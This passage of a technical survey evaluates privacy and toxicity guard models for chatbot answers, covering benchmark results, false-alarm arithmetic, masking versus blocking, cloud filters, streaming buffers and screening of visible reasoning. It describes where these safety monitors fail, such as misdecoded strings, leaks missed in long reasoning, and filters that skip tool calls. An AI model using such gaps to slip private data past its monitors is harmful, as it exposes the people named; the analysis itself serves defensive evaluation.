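The agent in the table is PrivacyEvalClaw, a language model that can call 33 tools before it gives a verdict. The tools include guards, simple PII detectors, text decoders, and a module that answers specific questions about privacy. Another module examines conflicting verdicts and tries to determine which claims the chatbot's answer supports.

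With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent agreed with the annotators 81.07% of the time, barely more than the much smaller Qwen3-8B did on its own. Agreement rose four points with the stronger Qwen3.6-Plus. The agreement table doesn't include results for either large model without tools, so it can't show how much of the agent's advantage comes from the tools.

Nakka and colleagues also tested the tools by having GPT-5.4-mini compare pairs of complete evaluations. It preferred the agent's process to that of the same model without tools in about 99% of cases, which is unsurprising because it was asked to reward depth of investigation. On the quality of the final result, the agent won only 46.57% of the comparisons, lost 27.14% and tied the rest.

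Removing the guards did not make the final results worse. Against a version without guard tools, the full agent won 24% of the comparisons on outcome and lost 34%. It also lost more often than it won against a version without the module that handles conflicting verdicts. The published percentages suggest that each comparison used far fewer than 350 cases, so the losses may be due to chance. Even so, these results give an operator little reason to think that adding a dozen guards to a good LLM judge would make its verdicts more accurate.

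### Why the guards disagreed

Some guards misread the chatbot's answer. In one case, a user asked for a woman's taxpayer number, and the chatbot replied with a string in a common text encoding. The string decodes to "Aladdin:open sesame", a harmless phrase. AprielGuard, a guard from the software company ServiceNow, wrongly decoded it as 123456789 and treated that as a taxpayer number. Granite Guardian classified the string as a disclosure without checking its content. One LLM judge correctly answered "no disclosure", but only because it wrongly concluded that the string contained the number and the encoding hid it.

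Better reading would fix these errors, but other disagreements come from different ideas of what a guard should flag. The table shows the verdicts Nakka and colleagues published for four answers that contained none of the requested private data. A dash means they gave no verdict for that guard.

| Answer | Granite Guardian | AprielGuard | RSafe | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a man's loan number as "[REDACTED]" | No risk | Safe | Safe | Harmful |
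| Tells the user to ask the authorities for a man's document number | No risk | Unsafe | Safe | Harmful |
| Tells a science fiction story about a hunt for a man's bank account number | No risk | Unsafe | – | – |
| Attacks a public figure in hostile language | No risk | Unsafe | – | Harmful |

Granite Guardian flagged answers only if they contained private data. AprielGuard flagged anything that might help someone obtain the data, while GuardReasoner flagged answers that seemed to go along with an improper request. An operator could reasonably want any of these policies, but a vote among the three models might not follow any of them consistently.

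The answer about the public figure is the clearest example of a response that is toxic but doesn't leak private information. The prompt asked for a medical report, and the model replied with a tirade about the work of the head of a taxpayers' association. AprielGuard correctly classed this as toxic content and harassment, but an operator who counts every "unsafe" label as a leak would get a false alarm. The same happens in another of the paper's cases, where the model ignores a request for someone's loan number and gives dangerous instructions on another subject, which is unsafe but reveals nothing about the loan.

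As far as Nakka and colleagues know, the Enron emails did not contain the values that the prompts asked for, so if a model gave a passport number for one of these people, it probably invented the number. The annotators were therefore mostly judging whether an answer looked like a disclosure, and many of the 218 positive cases probably revealed nothing true about the person named. A guard that reads only the prompt and the answer also can't tell real values from invented ones.

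The answers are also unusual because every prompt was an attempt to extract private data. In ordinary use, most answers disclose no private data, and a guard that wrongly flagged 41% of those answers would be unusable.

### Privacy, hate and violence in one test

*Shieldstral* compares ten guard models on a test with 52 narrow categories of harm in 12 groups. The privacy group contains PII disclosure, doxxing, trade secrets and identity theft. For each category, a language model rewrote a harmless text into two versions, one that fits the category and one that fits a closely related category. To test for doxxing, for example, the guard might have to flag a text that exposes someone in order to harm them and pass one that discloses personal data in some other way. A different language model checked the labels.

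The next table gives F1 scores in percent. A toxicity filter should catch bullying and violent threats. The last column covers the whole hate and harassment group.

| Guard | Doxxing | Bullying | Violent threats | Hate and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5, 4B | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | 93.4 | 74.7 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| Shieldstral, 3B | 87.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 93.4 |
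| ShieldGemma, 9B | 80.9 | 92.2 | 96.5 | 86.0 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 70.5 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 57.5 |
| Nemotron, 8B | 57.0 | 98.2 | 84.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 48.9 | 52.4 | 46.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 40.5 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 21.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| OmniGuard, 7B | 4.6 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 66.3 |

The top four guards are the ones that accept a policy from the operator. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 96.4 across the whole privacy group, almost the same as its 96.0 for hate and above its 91.4 for physical harm. Shieldstral scored 93.3 for privacy, 93.4 for hate and 90.0 for physical harm. These scores suggest that a model that can apply a written rule about hate can also apply one about privacy.

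This is a little surprising in Shieldstral's case, because only 2 of the 73 narrow categories that its developers used to generate training examples concerned privacy, while 15 concerned hate and harassment. The developers trained it to tell similar policies apart, and that skill seems to carry over to categories that are less common in its training data.

The low scores further down don't necessarily mean that a guard misses private data. If half the texts for a category fit it and the other half fit a related kind of harm, a guard that flags every harmful text would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of about 67. WildGuard can't do much better, because it reports only whether a text is harmful. It scored 54.4 for privacy, 57.5 for hate and 47.0 for physical harm, so privacy wasn't a particular weakness.

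OmniGuard scored 94.7 for PII disclosure but only 4.6 for doxxing. Llama Guard 4 had a similar but smaller gap, with scores of 95.0 and 48.9. This is possibly because these guards assign doxxing to another category, such as harassment, and so don't flag it as a privacy violation. If so, an operator who blocks every answer flagged as harmful would still block the doxxing, but one who acts only on privacy flags would let it through.

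Nemotron 3.5 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored even higher on PII disclosure, at 98.6 and 99.2. But both versions of each text are unsafe by design, so the test measures whether a guard can tell one kind of harm from another. Nearly all the hard decisions about leaks are about whether personal information is acceptable in an answer, which the test doesn't cover. For example, it doesn't show whether a guard would allow a florist's phone number, or a user's own address in a letter the user asked for.

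The texts are also synthetic, and guards that do very well on them can do worse on real text. Mistral's model card includes results on two toxicity benchmarks. ToxicChat consists of real prompts people sent to a chatbot, and RTP-LX has prompts and completions in 28 languages.

| Guard | ToxicChat | RTP-LX prompts | RTP-LX completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 84.1 | 70.3 | 93.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 79.8 | 83.9 | 94.6 |
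| Qwen3Guard | 75.6 | 67.3 | 93.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 72.2 | 86.1 | 95.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 62.4 | 36.7 | 79.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.0 | 43.9 | 66.5 |

Toxicity scores depend on the benchmark about as much as the PII detectors' scores do. Nemotron 3.5 scored 95.5 for hate and harassment on the synthetic texts but 72.2 on ToxicChat. The two tests define harm differently, so the switch to real prompts doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, a privacy score of 95 or more on synthetic texts could easily fall by a similar amount on real chatbot answers.

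### A study in which privacy scored worst

da Cruz Filho and colleagues found a much larger gap between privacy and other harms. Their aim was to build guards small enough to run on an ordinary processor. They used distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's labels, with Llama Guard 3 as the larger model. The main test set has 1,176 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The researchers had sorted its hazards into seven categories, four of which appear here with their F1 scores.

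| Model | Physical harm | Sexual content | Hate and defamation | Sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.775 | 0.734 | 0.513 | 0.389 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.610 | 0.762 | 0.634 | 0.417 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B, distilled | 0.698 | 0.631 | 0.463 | 0.416 |
| DistilBERT, distilled | 0.703 | 0.646 | 0.482 | 0.366 |
| MiniLM, distilled | 0.668 | 0.664 | 0.480 | 0.424 |

Every model scored near 0.40 on sensitive information and between 0.61 and 0.78 on physical harm and sexual content. Scores on hate were closer to those on sensitive information than to those on the other two categories. For MiniLM, the smallest model, hate and sensitive information differed by only about 0.06. The study's evidence that privacy is harder to recognise than toxicity is therefore weaker than its evidence that privacy is harder to recognise than violence.

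The researchers attribute the models' poor results in some categories to how those categories were defined rather than to model size. They argue this in detail only for harmful advice, another weak category, where a model with 8 billion parameters did as badly as one with 4 million. The models tended to label these prompts either as safe or as the crime the advice would help someone commit. For sensitive information, the researchers also mention a shortage of training examples.

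The definition probably lowered the privacy score, because the category combines privacy with intellectual property, and the researchers extended it to confidential company information. AILuminate supplies about 100 test prompts for each of its hazards, so around half of the 200 in this category probably concern intellectual property. A guard that recognised every request for somebody's address could still score badly if it missed requests for copyrighted text.

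The similar scores are weaker evidence about the definition than they seem, because the models aren't independent. Two are versions of Llama Guard 3, and the rest were trained on its labels. If Llama Guard systematically missed privacy violations, the models trained on its labels would have missed them too, whatever their size. The researchers acknowledge this risk. Testing guards from other companies on the same prompts would help show whether the definition or the shared labels explain the scores, but the researchers decided against it because those guards use different categories.

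Every item in the test is also a user's prompt, so the score of 0.40 measures how well the models recognise a request for sensitive information. Llama Guard might do better or worse on the answer, where the information would appear. This is one reason the score isn't directly comparable with Llama Guard 4's 95.0 for PII disclosure. That score also comes from a newer model and a test full of texts written to show that harm.

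### Systems that do both jobs

Developers who want to detect both toxicity and personal information usually give each its own output. *GLiNER2-Guardrails-PII-Multi* (Zaratiana and Newhauser) describes safety moderation and privacy filtering as two tasks that normally require two models, and presents a single small model that does both. GLiNER Guard, described earlier, also combines the two tasks, classifying a text and marking its personal information in one pass.

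Minko and colleagues made Omni, the largest version of GLiNER Guard, by training an existing model, GLiNER2 Multi, on safety and PII data. Comparing the two gives some idea of what a model loses by doing both jobs. Omni is much better at recognising harmful text, with an average F1 of 76.9 on safety benchmarks, up from 66.6. It is slightly worse at marking names, with an F1 of 83.1 on the Russian test collection, down from 85.2, measured before any further processing.

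The gap widened after fragments were merged as described earlier, with GLiNER2 Multi scoring 60.6 for names and Omni about 52. A compact version of GLiNER Guard, which Minko and colleagues trained from scratch for this purpose, scored 75.7. The choice of model and the software around it mattered more than whether the model also handled safety.

GLiNER Guard's safety scores are moderate by the standards of larger guards. The best guard in the comparison, YuFeng-XGuard, averaged 86.4 and has 8 billion parameters, compared with Omni's 209 million. Omni scored 99.7 on strongly harmful requests but only 58.9 on chatbot answers in a multilingual benchmark, where YuFeng-XGuard scored 79.2. That lower score is a drawback for checking answers. Minko and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a stronger guard.

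In the full GLiNER Guard system, the neural network's part in privacy detection is mainly to find names and addresses. Hand-written rules find phone, card and tax numbers, whichever model is running. Although the system was built to unify privacy detection and toxicity filtering, it still has separate parts for toxicity, names and structured identifiers.

OneShield, IBM's system for checking what goes into and comes out of language models, makes the separation explicit. DeLuca and colleagues divide its detectors into three types:

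- Classifiers label a sentence or paragraph, for example as violent or as related to self-harm.
- Extractors return the exact words that contain personal information, in 13 categories. An additional score uses the context of each item to judge how sensitive it is.
- Comparison detectors search for matches between the text and a store of documents, such as a company's confidential files.

The detectors run at the same time, and a separate program, the policy manager, combines their findings and selects an action. It might mask a phone number under one policy and only show a warning under another. Because the results arrive separately, the policy manager can treat an insult and an address in the same answer differently.

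The comparison detectors could also help an operator trace a phone number in an answer to its source by matching it against confidential customer files. DeLuca and colleagues report that their PII extractor outperformed the best open-source detectors, but for the reasons given earlier, a vendor's own comparison is weak evidence.

An operator can test whether an existing toxicity filter reacts to personal information by scoring a few hundred polite answers that contain none, adding an invented private address to each, and scoring them again. If the filter responds only to toxicity, the scores should hardly change. Running the same pairs through a guard model, once with its default settings and once with a question about private addresses, would show how much its detection of addresses depends on that question.

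## Thresholds, false alarms and what to do with a detection

After choosing a detector, an operator still has to decide what level of confidence should trigger an alarm and what should then happen to the answer. The two decisions depend on each other, because a false alarm that hides one word does less harm than one that blocks a whole reply.

### When leaks are rare

Suppose a chatbot gives one million answers, and 1,000 of them contain a leak. A detector with 95% recall catches 950 of the leaks. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the other 999,000 answers. Its precision is 950 ÷ (950 + 999), or about 49%, so about half of its alarms are false despite the low false positive rate.

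Most detectors look for several kinds of information, and each kind adds false alarms. Twelve categories that each wrongly flag 0.1% of clean answers can together flag up to 1.2% of them, or 11,988 answers, though the total is lower if the same answers trigger several categories. At that maximum, precision falls to about 7%. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same recall, the whole detector could wrongly flag only about one clean answer in 10,000.

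IBM's self-harm filter shows the same effect. DeLuca and colleagues first tested it on a balanced set of texts, where it had 96% precision and a 2% false positive rate. They then ran it on text that volunteers had submitted to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. On one part of these submissions, the false positive rate was only 0.24%, but precision fell to 37.5%, or five false alarms for every three correct detections. These figures imply that only about 0.14% of the texts concerned self-harm, which is why false alarms outnumbered correct detections despite the low false positive rate.

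Leaks pose a further problem because most personal information in chatbot conversations is probably there for a good reason. Hsu and Berlin found phone numbers in 0.41% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. At that rate, 4,100 of the million answers would contain phone numbers. Suppose that 1,000 of these are leaks and the rest give numbers for shops, helplines or the users themselves. A phone number detector with 95% recall that never mistook another number for a phone number would flag 3,895 answers, but only 950 of them (24%) would be leaks.

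### Choosing a threshold on real conversations

Because benchmarks contain so much personal information, Hsu and Berlin set their thresholds on 100,000 WildChat conversations instead. The earlier recall figures come from the lowest threshold that kept each detector within the 0.1% limit on false alarms. They repeated the comparison with limits of 0.25% and 0.5%. The table shows how recall on the synthetic AI4Privacy texts changed.

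| Identifier and detector | 0.1% limit | 0.25% limit | 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, Hsu and Berlin | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Phone number, Hsu and Berlin | 0.904 | 0.956 | 0.991 |
| Phone number, Privacy Filter | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.967 |
| Tax number, Hsu and Berlin | 0.854 | 0.899 | 0.953 |
| Card number, GLiNER2-PII | 0.568 | 0.706 | 0.815 |
| Social security number, NVIDIA GLiNER | 0.494 | 0.533 | 0.586 |

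The detector already finds nearly all email addresses, so there is no reason to loosen the limit for them. Loosening it for phone numbers helps, but each further step adds more false alarms per extra find. In a million answers, 1,000 of which contain a phone number, raising the limit on Hsu and Berlin's detector from 0.1% to 0.25% would find 52 more of these answers and add about 1,500 false alarms, or 29 for each extra find. Raising it from 0.25% to 0.5% would find only 35 more and add about 2,500 false alarms, or 71 for each. These figures are rough because the recall comes from synthetic texts and the false positive rate from real conversations.

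Calibration requires labels showing which conversations contain a phone number. Hsu and Berlin used GPT-5 Mini to label WildChat. An operator could skip labeling and treat every alarm as false, but correct alarms would then count toward the false-alarm limit. This method fails for phone numbers at a limit of 0.1%, because 0.41% of the conversations contain one. Several detectors also gave the maximum score of 1.0 to more conversations than the limit allowed, so no threshold could satisfy the limit.

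An operator that has no traffic yet can reasonably use WildChat as a substitute, but Hsu and Berlin warn that other traffic may need a new calibration. A maths tutor, for example, produces far more long numbers than a recipe assistant. WildChat conversations also include the users' messages, so an operator that checks only answers should calibrate only on the answers. The sample must also be large. In 2,000 clean answers, a false positive rate of 0.1% means two false alarms, and the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

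An operator with 12 categories could set one false-alarm limit for the whole detector and divide it among them. Splitting a 0.1% limit equally would give each category less than 0.01%, which would be wasteful because email addresses need very little of the allowance and tax numbers need much more.

### Mask, block, review or log

The table compares four things an operator can do when the detector raises an alarm.

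| Action | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the marked words | The user doesn't see them, but sees anything the detector missed | The user loses a name or number |
| Block the answer | The user sees none of the personal information | The user gets no answer |
| Hold it for review | A reviewer sees the information and decides | The user waits |
| Log the alarm only | The user sees the leak | The user notices nothing |

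The less harm an action does when the alarm is wrong, the lower the threshold can be. If the detector's score p is the true probability that an item is private, acting on it is worthwhile when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). This gives a threshold of

t = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing a private phone number is 50 times as bad as masking a harmless one, the threshold for masking is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If blocking a harmless answer is five times as bad as masking part of it, the threshold for blocking is 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%. Real scores are seldom true probabilities, as the many scores of exactly 1.0 on WildChat suggest, so an operator would have to check them against labelled answers before applying these thresholds. The harm from errors also differs by category, which justifies a lower threshold for card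 numbers than for first names.

Masking suits personal information because the rest of the answer is often still useful. A summary of a customer's complaint makes sense without the customer's phone number. Toxic answers are harder to repair. Removing "clown" from "you useless clown" leaves an insult, and dangerous instructions may contain no single word whose removal would make them safe. Most toxicity filters also don't mark which words are toxic.

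Blocking is still the better choice for some leaks. If a user asks where Helen Marsh lives and the software masks only the street address, the user can still read that she lives in the house with the green door. Blocking is also safer for answers with many personal items, as the earlier ten-item example showed.

Human review is accurate but slow. At one minute per alarm, the 1,949 alarms in the first example would take about 32 hours to check, and the 12,938 alarms from the 12-category detector would take about 216 hours. Human review can work where nobody is waiting for a reply. On InstructLab, IBM's software added a comment to suspicious submissions and held them until one of about ten volunteers or staff reviewed them. DeLuca and colleagues report that reviewers confirmed violations in 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions, or roughly 100. Chatbot users usually won't wait for a reviewer,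 so human review makes more sense for checking a sample of alarms afterwards.

It is sensible to start by only logging detections, although this does not protect anyone. An operator can run a new detector for a week without changing any answers, count the alarms, and set the thresholds before switching on masking.

### What cloud providers offer

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails that lets the operator choose what to do with a detection. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists three settings for each kind of personal information: block, mask, or take no action and only report what the filter found. A masked name becomes the label {NAME}. AWS suggests blocking for a chatbot that answers general questions from public documents, and masking for summaries of conversations between customers and service agents.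 This makes sense because those summaries often contain personal information, while general answers rarely need it.

Since April 2025, operators have been able to block or mask personal information in both prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). An operator could therefore let users type their own phone numbers but mask phone numbers in answers. However, the settings for each kind of information don't include a threshold, so an operator can only change the action or switch a category off, and can't trade misses against false alarms as Hsu and Berlin did.

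Microsoft's Azure service treats the two tasks differently. Microsoft lists personal information as a filter category beside hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and says its personal data filter analyses the model's answers. For the harm categories, Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes standard settings that range from filtering content of low, medium and high severity to filtering only high. Approved customers can also choose to receive labels without blocking. Severity is a natural scale for abuse but not for a phone number, which is equally complete whether it belongs to a florist or a private person.

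These products only partly fit the general pattern. Azure's severity settings offer blocking or labelling, which fits the pattern for toxicity, but AWS presents blocking and masking as equal options for personal information.

False alarms can stop such products from working. A booking assistant, for example, has to handle customers' names and phone numbers. Rehman (2025), a developer, reported on Microsoft's support forum that Azure's filters had stopped live bots from processing valid customer information, and that some emails and text messages had gone out without the correct conversation data. A forum moderator attributed this to the default content filters, which can block legitimate text. This is only one customer's account.

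The policy manager in IBM's OneShield can apply rules that combine detectors. In one of DeLuca and colleagues' examples, a policy allows a person's name or mildly abusive language on its own, but blocks a sentence that contains both a name and any detected hate. The policy manager also lets an operator use different rules in Europe and California without retraining a detector.

A filter can also miss information that it never receives. The AWS filter doesn't check what a model passes to its tools, such as programs that send emails or write files. AWS says the filter won't mask a customer's email address if a chatbot uses a tool to write it to a file. An operator whose chatbot uses tools therefore needs another check where the tool receives the text.

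### Streaming

Most chatbots stream their answers, so users see the text piece by piece while the model is still writing. A detector may receive "Call Ben on 123 456" before the model has written "7890". Six digits may not look like a phone number, so the software lets them through. When the last four arrive, the detector recognises the number, but most of it is already on the user's screen. The software can delete it from the page, though the user may already have read or copied it.

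The usual remedy is a buffer that holds back the most recent tokens and releases each one only after enough further text has arrived. If the model writes 50 tokens per second and the buffer holds 50 tokens, the answer starts one second late and then appears at its normal speed.

The buffer has to hold the longest item the detector should catch, plus any later words that help identify it. Fifty tokens should be enough for a phone number followed by "is her private mobile", but a buffer of that size won't always give the same result as checking the finished answer. OpenAI's Privacy Filter can in principle use clues up to 1,024 tokens further on, and waiting for that many would take about 20 seconds at the same speed.

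The detector also needs some of the text the user has already seen, because "7890" means little without the words before it. AWS advises operators not to give its detector single words or short phrases for this reason. Hsu and Berlin's method for long texts would also work here. Their software splits a text into 512-token chunks that overlap by 128 tokens, so a phone number cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. It then merges the results and removes duplicates.

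A program that looks only for numbers and email addresses can use a shorter delay. It can release ordinary words as soon as they are complete and pause only at a run of digits, which it holds until the run ends. Names and street addresses lack such clear signs, so detecting them requires the longer buffer.

Blocking is harder when answers are streamed. A filter that scores the whole answer has to wait for the last word, which means eight seconds for a 400-token answer at 50 tokens per second. An operator could instead score each sentence as the model finishes it and stop the answer at the first one the filter flags. This is usually acceptable for insults, because the user sees only the harmless sentences that came before, but the sentences before a leak may already have named the person or given part of the address.

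### Five gates on visible reasoning

Some chatbots show users their reasoning, which can contain personal details that the final answer omits. *Safer Reasoning Traces*, from March 2026, compares programs that could screen this text. The researchers gave six language models a synthetic personal detail, such as an email address, and then asked for it back. They ran 100 tests per model for each of 11 kinds of information. The models repeated the detail in 86.3% of tests when asked to reason step by step, compared with 52.3% when asked directly.

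The study counts every repetition of personal information as a leak because it assumes the chatbot has a rule against restating it. In the tests, the information was supposedly the user's own, so showing it to that user would do little harm. The danger is greater if someone else can read the stored reasoning.

The researchers then ran five gates on the step-by-step outputs:

- A set of rules looked for signs such as "@" in an email address or "+" in a phone number.
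- A word-frequency classifier, trained on 2,220 short examples, learned which words and pairs of words tend to accompany personal information.
- GLiNER2, a small model that marks spans, raised an alarm if it found a matching item with a score above 0.4.
- Two LLM judges, o4-mini and Claude Opus, each received the output and the kind of information to look for.

To reflect the damage a leak could do, the study uses a risk-weighted F1:

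F1_risk = (sum of w × F1 over all kinds of information) ÷ (sum of w)

The weight w is 1 for names, sex, job titles and companies, 3 for birth dates, phone numbers, email addresses and two kinds of network address, and 9 for card and social security numbers. The weights add up to 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 37, so card and social security numbers determine almost half the score.

The next table compares the gates. The first results column adds up the study's detailed counts, which cover about 5,700 leaks, and the other two come from the study's summary.

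| Gate | Share of leaks caught | Recall in the summary | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 39% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 34% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2 | 97% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 90% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The two recall figures for GLiNER2 can't both be right. The summary averages the results slightly differently, which explains the small gaps for the other gates but not a drop from 97% to 56%. The detailed counts are probably correct, because they reproduce GLiNER2's published risk-weighted scores. If so, GLiNER2 caught more leaks than the Opus judge, and the study's conclusion that the judge had the highest recall is wrong.

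GLiNER2 also raised many false alarms. DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models, repeated the card number in only one of 100 tests. GLiNER2 caught that case, but its F1 of 0.020 means it also flagged at least 96 of the 99 outputs without a leak. For Qwen3, it flagged all 56 outputs that didn't repeat the card number. Perhaps it flagged the phrase "credit card number" when a model declined to give one. Leaks were so common in most tests that these errors hardly lowered the average score. On a real chatbot, where leaks are rare, a gate like this would be useless for card numbers without a higher threshold.

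The Opus judge had a different weakness, which was that it missed many of the leaks from DeepSeek-R1. It caught all or nearly all the leaks from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, but only 61% of DeepSeek's and none of its 192 leaked network addresses. The study suggests that DeepSeek's long reasoning disguises personal information. That is doubtful, because the researchers counted a leak only when the original detail appeared in full, apart from differences in capitalization or spacing, and GLiNER2 found most of the same addresses.

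The simple rules found 144 of those 192 addresses and every leaked email address, but no names. An operator using both the rules and the Opus judge would have caught at least 87% of DeepSeek's leaks, compared with 33% for the rules alone and 61% for the judge alone.

The study attributes the gap between the two judges to the stronger model, but the Opus judge also had longer instructions, with a list of risk levels and examples. The study also names latency, the time a gate takes, as one of its criteria but gives no timings, so it can't show which gate would be quick enough for live answers.

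### Speed and cost

Hsu and Berlin measured the speed of four detectors on 600 WildChat texts of varying length, using one powerful graphics processor (GPU). The last column converts their figures into the time needed to process a million texts.

| Detector | GPU memory (GiB) | Typical delay (ms) | Texts per second | Hours per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Berlin | 0.33 | 19.9 | 59.65 | 4.7 |
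| GLiNER2-PII | 5.77 | 26.6 | 30.78 | 9.0 |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 11.03 | 76.5 | 13.43 | 20.7 |
| Privacy Filter | 6.25 | 173.9 | 6.05 | 45.9 |

All four are fast enough to check a finished answer without most users noticing. Differences in speed matter more with streaming, where the detector may run many times on one answer. Over eight runs, Privacy Filter would need about 1.4 seconds of computing and Hsu and Berlin's detector about 0.16 seconds. Privacy Filter is the slowest although it uses only about 50 million of its 1.4 billion parameters for each token, so the number of active parameters is a poor guide to speed.

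OneShield runs its detectors in parallel, so its delay depends on the slowest one, the PII detector. DeLuca and colleagues report an average of 0.521 milliseconds for prompts of up to 150 tokens, which is so much faster than the other figures that they may have meant seconds. The delay grows in proportion to text length, so long answers would take several times as long.

Language models cost much more to run. Nakka and colleagues compared PrivacyEvalClaw, their 33-tool agent, with a single call to the same language model.

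| | Single judge | PrivacyEvalClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per case | 1,324 | 110,566 |
| Tokens written per case | 984 | 3,636 |
| Cost per case | $0.00179 | $0.02620 |
| Cost per million cases | $1,790 | $26,200 |

The agent used almost 50 times as many tokens but cost only about 15 times as much, because nearly all the extra tokens were ones it read, which are cheaper than those it wrote. Nakka and colleagues say they haven't optimised the cost, and that stopping earlier and limiting repeated tool calls would reduce it. Even so, the agent agreed with human annotators barely more often than a much smaller single judge did, so it is hard to justify running it on every answer. It is better suited to investigating a few hundred disputed cases.

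### Running a cheap detector first

An operator can lower these costs by running a small detector on every answer and sending only the flagged ones to a language model. Hsu and Berlin designed their detector for this role. In the 12-category example, the first detector flags 12,938 of the million answers. Checking those would cost about $23 with a single judge and about $340 with PrivacyEvalClaw. Nearly 99% of answers would also reach users without the extra delay.

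The second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real leaks and 10% of the false alarms. Of the 950 leaks the first detector caught, 855 remain, along with about 1,200 false alarms. Precision rises from 7% to about 42%, while overall recall falls from 95% to 85.5%.

The first threshold should be low because the second check never runs on an answer that the first detector passed. The first detector must also cover every kind of information that matters. Hsu and Berlin's detector covers 12 kinds of structured identifier but not names or street addresses, so it would pass the answer that reveals where Helen Marsh lives. Adding a name and address detector would fix this, but harmless names are common, so it would also flag many more answers and make the saving smaller than in the example.

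The second check is also a good place to add context. The operator could give the judge the user's question and the source of the phone number for 13,000 answers, even if doing so for a million would be too slow or expensive. But if the judge runs on another company's servers, the operator is sending that company the answers most likely to contain private data.

### Personal information in the detector's own logs

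A detector that records everything it finds builds up a list of phone numbers, addresses and card numbers. Anyone who obtained that list would have the private details without searching conversations for them.

Masking an answer doesn't necessarily remove the information from the operator's records. When the AWS filter masks a phone number, the report it returns to the operator's software still contains the original number so that the software can use it. If the operator has turned on request logging for the model, the log also stores the original prompt, even when the filter blocks it, according to AWS. The operator therefore has to protect that log separately, although Datadog, which sells monitoring software, advises AWS customers to use blocking rather than masking to keep sensitive data out of logs.

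LLM judges can create more copies of a leaked number by quoting it when they explain a verdict. *Safer Reasoning Traces* reports that its judge tended to be wordy and was told not to repeat or quote anything. But the example of a clean verdict given to the Opus judge included the full text of the output, so a judge that followed it would copy any leak it had missed into its reply.

For most purposes, a log needs only the item's category, position and length, the score, the action taken and the detector version. These are enough to count alarms and notice a sudden rise. Replacing each phone number with a hash, a code calculated from it, gives weak protection, because a computer can hash every possible ten-digit number and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

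Operators need some original text because a category and a score aren't enough to tell whether an alarm was correct. A small random sample, open to a few reviewers and deleted after a fixed time, would be enough to check precision. To estimate how many leaks the detector misses, the sample must also include answers it didn't flag.
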